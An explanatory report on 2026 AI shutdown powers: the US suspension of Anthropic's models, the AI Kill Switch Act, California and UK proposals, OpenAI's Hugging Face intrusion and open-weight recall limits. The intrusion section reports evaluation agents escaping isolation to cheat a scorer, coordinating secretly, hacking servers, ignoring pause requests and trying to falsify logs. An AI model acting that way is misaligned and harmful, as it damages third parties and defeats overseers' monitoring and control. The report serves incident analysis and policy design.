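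The suspension may also have had a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection. The government left comparable models alone, which fed the suspicion, but officials would also have done this if they sincerely believed that no other model was comparable to Mythos.

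### Authority to give such an order

Hardly anyone in the dispute argued against letting the government stop a dangerous model. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to do so, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the letter, Amodei had called for a power to block deployments that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standards and the procedure. Krikorian asks for a published threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and an independent check on it.

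An emergency weakens the case for full procedure beforehand. If a jailbreak were opening power grids to attack, a week of hearings would delay the suspension too long. That supports suspending the models before explaining why, but the explanation should follow soon afterwards. Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for the factual basis, the criteria for restoring access and the name of the person who would decide. They also asked whether Commerce had judged other companies' models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

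On 2 June, ten days before the order that led to the suspension, the administration issued an executive order that set up voluntary government testing before release and declined to authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Kessler later made the voluntary system seem less voluntary when he testified that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it. In July, members of Congress introduced a bill to create an explicit shutdown power.

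### Defenders and foreign customers

Security professionals objected within two days, and more than 80 had signed an open letter by 14 June. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 signatories two days later. They argued that the order took the best tools away from people who repair software while attackers kept their own. Glasswing's members, about 200 firms by early June, lost access to Mythos, which they had used to find flaws in their own systems.

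The harm done by two or three weeks of suspension is harder to estimate. Krikorian reports that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release, all found by Mythos Preview. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws across 281 open-source projects, but maintainers had patched only 97 of them. These figures show that the model was useful, but they also suggest that many projects had more known flaws than they could repair, so a short pause in finding new ones may have done them little harm. It would have done more harm to a company with enough staff to fix what the model found.

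The lasting effect may be abroad. Customers in Europe lost the models with no warning and no appeal, and Fortune (2026) reports that this unsettled businesses more than the dispute itself. The European Union depends on foreign countries for over 80% of its digital products and infrastructure. *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* (Newman, 2026) reports that the European Commission responded that such measures must not be discriminatory, and that its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, called for cooperation and described Europe as an economic opportunity and not a security risk.

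France's official advisory council on AI, the French AI and Digital Council, saw the suspension as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. Its *Dependence Day* (2026), published three days after the order, proposed measures to increase European digital autonomy. According to The Decoder, some researchers wanted large joint investment in European models, while others thought Europe could not catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Europe also lacks the large data centres and power generation needed to develop its own models on that scale.

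Customers can protect themselves more quickly by hosting models themselves, because a foreign government can't order a provider to disconnect those models. The suspension gave European companies an obvious reason to consider doing so. But calls for independence are weaker evidence that companies will switch than cancelled contracts are, and a company that moved to a less capable model would get worse results every day. Some may instead keep a second model ready, which would protect them from an order aimed at one provider, though not from one that covered all American models.

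### Whether finer controls would help

If a provider can only stop a model for everyone, any urgent order to stop it becomes a worldwide one. The commentary *The Once And Future Fable #2* concludes that people should work out how to take a model down before they need to, because otherwise they may do it haphazardly. For a hosted model, that means being able to withhold it by customer, region or function, and testing in advance that each control works and that the remaining users keep their service. Anthropic's experience gives some idea of how well each control would work.

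Stopping access by customer works well when the provider knows its customers. Anthropic removed the telecommunications company this way, and Mythos returned customer by customer. It works less well for hundreds of millions of accounts opened with only an email address. Stopping access by region is quick, but anyone with a VPN can get around it, so it deters casual users more than spies.

Stopping by function targets the danger most directly and doesn't require checking users' nationality. It was also part of how the dispute ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts more harmless programming work. A functional stop fails if users can get past the filter by changing their prompts, which was the government's complaint. As a cruder stopgap, Anthropic could perhaps have sent all programming requests to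 Opus 4.8 while it repaired the classifier, since code is easier to recognise than bad intent. Programmers would have lost Fable for two weeks, but other users could have kept it.

None of this would have helped if Lutnick wanted the models offline altogether, as the official's account suggests, since the government could have rejected every narrower option. Finer controls would at least have made that choice visible, because Anthropic could have offered a partial stop and the government would have had to refuse it.

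The stronger objection is that precise controls make it politically easier to deny access to particular people. The June order hurt American companies as well as foreign ones, and Anton Leicht, a policy analyst quoted by Zvi, expected it to collapse partly because of the domestic resistance this would cause. Had Anthropic been able to distinguish users by nationality, Americans at home would have kept Fable and had less reason to complain. Foreign hospitals and banks might then have waited much longer to regain access.

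In the letter of 26 June that partially restored access, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick exempted organisations named in an annex, and their foreign employees, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, put the number of companies and institutions at more than 100. For them, this was much better than a total shutdown. But the list also let one official remove a competitor, a critic or an ally's supplier without affecting anyone else.

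The danger depends largely on what the control sorts by. A stop by function treats all users alike, so the person ordering it can't easily use it to punish one of them. A stop by customer is open to abuse but often necessary, such as when one account is attacking others. A duty to give that customer reasons and a prompt appeal would limit the abuse. Sorting by nationality has the worst balance of risk and benefit. It requires identity checks on everyone, nationality is a poor guide to whether a person is dangerous, and any later government can use the control once it exists. A provider could reasonably build and test the first two but not the third, although a government determined to exclude foreigners might then shut the model down for everyone again.

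## The AI Kill Switch Act and other powers to order a shutdown

The June order relied on export law, which Congress did not write for shutting down chatbots. On 23 July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a power for that purpose. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the bill, the developer would keep control of the shutdown mechanism, but the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the developer to use it.

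Congress has not passed the bill. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January, after which a member would have to reintroduce it. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, listed at least 11 cosponsors by early October, including two Republicans.

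### Which companies, and which controls

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the text that Lieu's office published, covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. The bill applies to a company that operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to others over a network. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The bill can therefore apply to a large software company that resells another firm's model. It exempts anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

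The revenue test, read literally, could exclude a new model. Claude Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025, so the bill might not have covered it when the government wanted it stopped. The secretary could close this gap when updating both definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. The secretary could also use these updates to cover smaller companies or exempt larger ones.

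A covered company must be able to stop the model from generating output, cut off users' access and shut the system down. It must also be able to suspend a single account, user or pattern of use. Either the company or the secretary may identify the account, and the suspected risk can be as minor as a breach of the company's terms of service.

The bill is less firm about measures milder than a shutdown. When writing the detailed rules, the secretary must consider graduated responses, including slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the ability to slow a model as a requirement, but the secretary could consider this and still not require it. An official who later wanted a partial stop might find that the company had never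 built one. The bill also doesn't require companies to test their controls or to give customers their own way to stop the model.

### What counts as an incident

The secretary may give an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill's definition includes unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. It also includes cases where the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down, or hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitor, even if no one is harmed.

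The broadest category is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill lists serious examples, such as a system gaining access to its own weights without permission, but the definition is not limited to them. Taken literally, it would include an agent that kept haggling over a price after its user had told it to place the order.

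The secretary can issue an emergency order only after finding that an incident has already happened. The bill mentions credible risk only in the graduated measures that the secretary must consider, although Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praises it in Lieu's announcement for letting the government act on a credible risk of catastrophe.

Neither event the sponsors cite clearly meets this test. In June the government acted on a jailbreak that, on the public evidence, had harmed nobody. The July intrusion began during an internal test, and as Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill excludes incidents inside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left by the time they reached Hugging Face.

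### One incident, from first alarm to reopening

Suppose the bill is law, and a covered developer sells a hosted model to 3,000 businesses. One of them, an electricity company, uses an agent to reroute power during repairs. The company's engineers tell the agent to stop, but it continues with a second set of credentials, and 40,000 homes lose power for three hours.

The electricity company can revoke all the agent's credentials without anyone's permission, which is the narrowest way to stop it. The bill doesn't help the company do this, because the duties fall on the developer. The developer can suspend the electricity company's account, or block every agent that controls power switches, before any official is involved. The developer has 15 days to report the incident, so the secretary may learn of it from the news before the report arrives.

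Interfering with a shutdown instruction is a covered incident, so the secretary may now act. The secretary has almost unchecked discretion over the technical question of whether the agent interfered or a faulty program retried a command. The bill sets no standard of proof and requires no finding by independent engineers. The secretary acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement.

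The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, which here favours suspending one account or one kind of use. But the secretary could reason that every copy has the same fault and order the developer to shut the model down for all 3,000 customers. The bill does not limit orders to customers in the United States or require the secretary to explain why a narrower stop would have failed.

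A hospital that depends on the model could lose it without warning. The secretary must weigh disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but the clause on emergency orders doesn't repeat this duty. The developer must notify customers as soon as practicable, which could be after the service stops. It must also preserve the model's weights and activity records and confirm that it has obeyed the order. The department then verifies compliance, and the secretary sends Congress a report, for which the bill sets no deadline.

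The developer has 48 hours after the order arrives to ask the secretary who issued it to reconsider, and the model stays off in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The developer can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, apparently without waiting for the secretary's answer. The bill gives the hospital and the other customers no right to petition anyone.

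The secretary has the most discretion over when to lift an order. The bill does not specify when an order ends, what evidence would justify lifting it, or whether customers could return in stages. A developer that repairs the fault on the tenth day is too late to ask for reconsideration, so it must persuade the secretary or go to court. After 60 days it can no longer sue under the bill, although it could argue that a refusal to lift the order is a new decision that it can challenge. Congress could fix much of this by making each order lapse after, say, two weeks unless the secretary renewed it and gave reasons.

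Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully specified when a stopped system may run again.

### How much it matters that the company holds the switch

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that the bill gives Homeland Security no direct access to developers' servers and no universal switch. An official therefore can't turn off a model by accident, and a hacker who breaks into the department doesn't gain control of one. The developer's engineers also see each order before it takes effect, so they can point out a mistake or suggest a narrower stop.

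A company's size determines whether it could afford to refuse an order. The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for violating the bill's ordinary duties and $20 million a day for violating its duties on emergency orders. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a $20 million daily fine would soon ruin it. A company with $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and could pay that fine for weeks while it disputed the order. The department must hold a hearing before it fines anyone, but it can also ask the Attorney General to sue.

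Most companies would probably obey a shutdown order at once, as Anthropic did in June. If the company complies, the main difference from a government-held switch is a short delay in which the company can object. That delay could prevent an obvious error, but it would do little to stop a determined official, and customers would lose the service whoever held the switch.

A company might also fail to obey because its switch doesn't work. The bill excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The clause presumably protects companies from punishment for small faults, but it makes no exception for emergencies. A developer whose shutdown control failed during the power cut could avoid a penalty by repairing it three weeks later.

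### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047 would have left the decision to stop with the developer. The state legislature passed it in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant ending the model's training and stopping the copies and derivatives that the developer controlled, including versions retrained for a particular purpose. The definition excluded copies under other people's control, so a developer that had released its weights would not have had to stop copies it could not reach.

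SB 1047 also required a developer carrying out a shutdown to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. H.R. 9917 requires the secretary to consider that risk only when writing the rules, so the California bill would have been more useful to the hospital.

SB 1047 gave no official an emergency power like the one in Lieu's bill, although TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful*, a collection of expert comments, calls its switch "government-accessible". The developer had to set out in advance when it would shut a model down and apply those conditions itself. This protected companies from political orders but relied on a developer to stop its own product.

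### Britain's last-resort clause

British legislators have proposed a power that covers data centres as well as AI models. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding it to a cybersecurity bill, with 11 sponsors from several parties. His clause is recorded in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). The campaign group ControlAI describes working with him on it in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The clause was before the House of Commons on 16 June, but the bill went to the House of Lords without it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a revised version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), dated 14 August.

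His clause would allow regulations that let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system on which many people or essential services in the UK rely. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer systems, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of, for example, severe and large-scale harm to human life. This test excludes the minor incidents that could trigger an order under H.R. 9917, but it lets the government act before a catastrophe happens.

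Shutting down a data centre stops every model running there, including open-weight ones, along with any other services it hosts, such as a hospital's patient records system. The option to stop a single AI system is narrower, but the minister would depend on a foreign company to comply if the model were hosted abroad.

The British clause covers practical matters that the American bill omits. Operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, provide secure channels for receiving one and hold regular emergency exercises. Before resuming, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another, although the clause doesn't specify who would approve the restart. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate.

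Under the clause, an operator that failed to meet the requirements would commit a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The regulations could also let officials close an operator's premises and turn off its systems if the minister reasonably believed that it had committed this offence or was about to.

Operators could challenge this enforcement in the High Court, which could cancel the measures or award compensation. The clause gives no similar right against the original shutdown order, so an operator that obeyed would have to rely on ordinary judicial review. The Lords version also adds a subsection on sentencing without updating the cross-references that follow, so the duty to notify an operator of its right to go to court now mistakenly refers to the sentencing provision.

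### Objections to a mandated switch

A control that can stop a model for every customer is a valuable target, because an attacker who stole the right credentials or convincingly forged an order could cut off thousands of organisations at once. The switch may also be useless when it is most needed. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it.

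For hosted models, some of the risk that attackers could exploit a shutdown switch already exists. Anthropic had the ability to turn off its models in June without a law requiring a switch. But a mandate might encourage companies to make a full shutdown quicker and easier, and shared federal standards could give several of them the same weakness. The sponsors' announcement does not address this objection, and the bill's main protection is an exemption from public-records laws for information that companies submit. Congress could add the British requirement for secure channels. It could also require two people at a company to approve a full shutdown, while letting one engineer suspend a single account.

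Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute is more worried about officials. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he predicts that the power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. A recent case gives his fear some support. TechRound reports that a federal judge found that the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech. An official who wanted to punish a developer under H.R. 9917 would need to identify an incident, but a model with millions of users will sooner or later pursue a goal nobody intended.

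Lieu says the government needs "clear authority and process", and his office calls the use of export law in June awkward. The bill would improve on the June order by adding a defined trigger, a report to Congress and a specified route to court. But it doesn't repeal or limit the export powers, so an official who found the new procedure inconvenient could still use the old one. Mike Litvinenko, a technology executive quoted by TechRound, would give the power to a public body with technical expertise, a clear standard of evidence and court oversight. H.R. 9917 provides for court oversight but sets no standard of evidence, and it gives the final decision to a member of the president's cabinet.

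The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. That result shows support for making companies keep a switch, but it doesn't show who voters think should be able to order its use.

Thierer also expects companies to meet the government's minimum and then stop competing on safety. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues in Lieu's announcement that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers who would otherwise hesitate. If he is right, companies have a commercial reason to exceed the minimum. Neither man offers evidence about AI companies. Reason points to the American drone industry, which it says regulators held back with years of approvals, but H.R. 9917 requires no approval before release. The secretary would have to revisit the rules every year and could raise the minimum, but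 is not required to.

The hardest objection to answer is that a developer can stop only the copies it controls. A company that publishes a model's weights and sells no access to it falls outside H.R. 9917. A cloud company that sells access to the same model might be covered, but it could stop only the copies on its own servers. The secretary may consider how weights are released when revising the definitions, but no revision would enable a developer to stop copies on other people's machines.

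The same problem can arise with a hosted model. Under the bill, a model that gains access to its own weights without permission has caused a covered incident, but by then it may have copied them to a server that the developer can't reach. A shutdown order would then stop the copies serving paying customers but not the one on that server.

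## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, stopped by its target

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and its security team shut them out without knowing who ran them. An order to shut down a model has to go to the company running it, and for a week nobody knew which company that was. OpenAI realised on 20 July that the agents were its own, but it had already begun stopping them for another reason.

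### The test and the attack

OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, on ExploitGym. This set of 898 tasks measures how well an agent can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had left off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from agents working on other tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the set included 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, reached the internet and exchanged tips on an improvised message board.

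The research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Most already had the right answer but believed the scorer would reject it because of how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the agents were continuing the attack for a higher score they could not get. Some agents declined to take part. Those that joined sometimes got in each other's way, and one complained on the board that other attackers were blocking its work on Hugging Face's servers and had "ignored our pause requests".

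The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, except the date of the last action at Hugging Face, which comes from Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes that reconstruction.

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
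| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's on-call staff to the ExploitGym run, and they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the internal service hosting the board offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents extract the first secrets from a Hugging Face server |
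| 13 July, 14:14 | Agents take their last recorded action at Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity on its own network |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

### Hugging Face shuts its own doors

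Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without having authority over any model. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes closing the paths the attacker had used to get in, rebuilding the affected machines and revoking stolen credentials. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that the company's security team also cut network access. Each step acted on something Hugging Face owned and would have worked equally well against a human attacker. On 16 July the company still did not know whether the attacker was using a hosted model or an open-weight one.

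The last recorded action came about 58 hours after the agents extracted their first secrets. In that time, over a weekend, they gained control of machines in several clusters and copied four private code repositories. Security tools had raised alerts during the attack, but noze reports that nobody gave them a high enough priority. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

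Hugging Face may not deserve all the credit for ending the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish. Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions on 11 July and 3,892 the next day, so the attack was probably already weakening before the network cut. But the agents carried out another 1,130 actions on 13 July, and somebody still had to shut them out.

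Hugging Face's independence had one limit. When it tried to use commercial hosted models to analyse the attack, their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. A victim that relied entirely on hosted models might have had to investigate without them.

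After Hugging Face shut the agents out, they could still act against others. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that the agents had also used accounts on four other services during the attack. Hugging Face could not close those accounts or retrieve the files the agents had already taken. Between 13 and 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster on the company's own network. More than six days passed between the last action at Hugging Face and OpenAI's first move to stop the runs.

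Better communication might have shortened that gap. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Hugging Face's investigation found the name of an OpenAI server, although it is unclear when. If its staff had the name by 17 July, a routine way of reporting a suspicious server to its owner could have led to a stop two days earlier. Instead, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

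### OpenAI halts the agents at their source

OpenAI's incident responders made the second stop. They acted five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July, but 22 days after the alert of 27 June. On 27 June, on-call staff had traced the suspicious activity to the evaluation and found that the agents were using a message board. The staff could have ended the run but decided they didn't need to, and two weeks later the agents were inside Hugging Face.

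The response on 5 July was stronger but addressed only part of the problem. The leaders handling it did not understand why the message board mattered, although another team had seen an agent using one in May. They repaired the service the agents had misused, and the evaluations resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this history as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's staff had the technology to intervene in June but misjudged the danger, whereas nobody had that technology in most of the missed stops that Perez found among highly autonomous systems.

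The delay on 19 July, while responders investigated, also gave agents time to read 956 stored secrets and take control of a machine on OpenAI's network. One agent solved its assigned task at 17:34, three minutes before the responders began stopping the runs.

OpenAI then widened the stop over ten days. It had blocked all new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, and by 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the research model's family. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had overlooked. OpenAI owned all these copies and could stop them without anyone's permission, but it still had to find them.

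Customers kept access to GPT-5.6 Sol throughout. OpenAI stopped only particular uses, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone in June. Leaving the commercial version running seems reasonable, because Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. OpenAI also found that its products' normal instructions and software could reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, but it ran the tests itself and used a single evaluation.

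Halting the agents did not remove what they had left behind. OpenAI had to ask other companies to revoke credentials and arrange the removal of files from an outside service. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found material from the earlier attack in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the first model's agents that morning would not have prevented this, because the material was already in OpenAI's systems.

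### The pause in training

The third stop was a precaution, since OpenAI had already halted the agents. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, four weeks after OpenAI had connected its agents to the attack, Axios reported the two-week pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In its account of 26 August, OpenAI does not identify who in the company ordered the pause.

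OpenAI used the pause to strengthen and test the security of its research systems, and moved staff to safety work. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August according to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The pause did not affect models already in use and could not affect other developers. OpenAI expects many of other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

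### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI now requires monitoring of the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and is using tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those paged can end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

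In June the staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule they would need evidence that nothing was wrong before letting a run continue. If the notice and the check each took the full half hour, the pause would come after an hour, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July.

The rule might still have failed on 27 June. The staff found the agents' misconduct and judged it tolerable, rather than mistaking a real alert for a false one. A time limit helps in such a case only if the company has already classed the conduct as severe and does not let staff dismiss the alert on the grounds that the damage looks minor.

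OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents often described their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so detecting this incident in hindsight is weak evidence that it would detect the next one. A page would also have achieved little if the person receiving it had again decided to let the run continue.

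OpenAI plans to rely less on that person. It is building software to end an evaluation if nobody answers a page within a short time, and tools to halt every run of a given kind across the company. Its stated "end goal" is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues.

The speed of the July attack is a good argument for this. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to controlling machines across several clusters in under 13 hours, so a slow review could miss most of an attack. In a developer's own research, a wrongful stop usually interrupts an experiment and wastes some computing time, so it is reasonable to act on weak evidence. If OpenAI extended automatic shutdown to its customers' agents, a false alarm could halt ordering, payments or repairs at many companies at once, and the case for human review would be stronger.

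An automatic trigger also needs records that the agents cannot alter. The agents tried to falsify the record of their own actions to fool the scorer. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read, but a shutdown system would give future agents another reason to try.

### Who holds the power, and who can check it

This is a developer's power over its own fleet, and OpenAI sets the terms. The company is writing severity levels that will determine how it responds to different behaviours, including attempts to get round security boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. It has also promised to clarify who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve its return, but it did not assign these decisions to particular people in its August report.

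The restart on 7 July suggests that restarting a run calls for more caution than stopping one. Any responder should be able to halt a run, since halting one by mistake does little harm. Restarting could require approval from someone who does not need the test results and has seen every team's warnings. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to its leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees safety and security, might provide this check. OpenAI reports that both reviewed its response but does not say that either can order a stop or veto a restart.

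Outsiders have seen much less of how OpenAI halted the runs than of the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI requested the METR and Redwood investigation and limited it to a period ending on 13 July, six days before the company began halting the runs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings, and the investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies. The investigators therefore can't confirm that the 30-minute rule works or that the company found every copy of the research model.

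Within those limits, Wijk and colleagues had substantial access. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 full records of agents' runs. They took no payment but accepted computing credits worth roughly $400,000. They acknowledge that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who depends on a developer's invitation has a reason to be tactful.

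METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. It wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* goes further, asking for the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents. If companies refuse, the reader would consider requiring this by law for incidents above a set severity. A legal duty would prevent developers from avoiding scrutiny by not inviting investigators.

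Hugging Face could check OpenAI's account of the attack independently. Its logs had recorded the attack on its systems, and its staff could compare the credentials and server names they had found with OpenAI's account. But a victim can verify only what reached its own systems, so Hugging Face could not tell from its logs whether OpenAI had since stopped every agent.

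## Open-weight models, which no one can recall

OpenAI needed ten days to stop every copy of its research model, although it owned them all. The publisher of an open-weight model owns few of the copies in use and usually doesn't know where the rest are. Each holder can stop its own copy at any time, but nobody, including the publisher, can stop them all.

### What a withdrawal reaches

An open model's weights are a set of files that a user can download from a model hub, a website that hosts models, and load with a free program such as llama.cpp. The program can then run the model without contacting the publisher or even connecting to the internet. Google's Hugging Face page for one version of its open model Gemma 3, *gemma-3-27b-it-qat-q4_0-gguf*, lists the commands for doing this. The model has 27 billion weights, which would take up about 54 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Google rounded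 them to about 4 bits each, which cuts the size to roughly 14 gigabytes, small enough for a good laptop.

If the publisher deletes such a page, nobody can download the files from it, but people who already have them can keep using them. Cloud companies that offer the model have their own copies, and each decides for itself when to end its service. Derivatives, which are versions that other people have compressed or retrained for a particular purpose, also survive, and most of them are complete sets of files that work without the original.

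A withdrawal can still break some deployments by accident. The commands on Google's page fetch the weights from Hugging Face by name. If a company's software fetched them this way each time it started a new server, its running servers would keep working after a deletion, but new ones would fail. Some derivatives contain only small adjustments to the original weights, so a new user would have to find the original elsewhere. Anyone who had kept a copy of the original weights would avoid both problems.

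### Google removes Gemma from one website

On 30 October 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive about false statements by Gemma and told the company to "Shut it down until you can control it." When asked whether she had been accused of rape, the model produced a false story about a relationship with a state trooper during a 1987 election campaign, with links to news articles that did not exist. Her campaign was in 1998, and nobody had ever made such an accusation.

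The next day Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. VentureBeat's *Developers beware* quotes the company's explanation that non-developers had been asking the model factual questions there. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, which lets other software send requests to a model. The removal therefore took away the public's easiest way to use Gemma, but the model kept running, even on Google's own servers.

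In a second letter, on 19 November, Blackburn (2025) objected that developers had already exported the weights and built them into hundreds of applications, which the removal did not stop. Her technical point was correct. She also wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded the model, but one person or company can download a model many times. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) reports over 400 million downloads of all Gemma models since 2024 and more than 100,000 variants, but its download total can also include repeat downloads. Neither download figure gives the number of copies running.

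Gemma 3 was still easy to obtain in August 2026, ten months after the removal. Google still offered the weights on its Hugging Face page. PyTorch, the organisation behind a popular machine-learning toolkit, offered a compressed version called *gemma-3-27b-it-AWQ-INT4*. A repository labelled ModelScope, the name of a Chinese model hub, held another copy on an unrelated company's server.

Ordinary product changes seem to have ended more hosted versions than the controversy did. Google released Gemma 4 on both AI Studio and its API in April 2026, returning the Gemma family to the AI Studio website after five months. Soon afterwards, a developer complained in the Google forum thread *Gemma 3 discontinued* that Google had given less than a month's notice by email before ending Gemma 3 on its API. LLM Gateway's *Gemma 3 27B*, which lists companies that host the model, shows that the cloud firm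 Nebius stopped offering it on 30 April. These changes did not affect people running the weights themselves.

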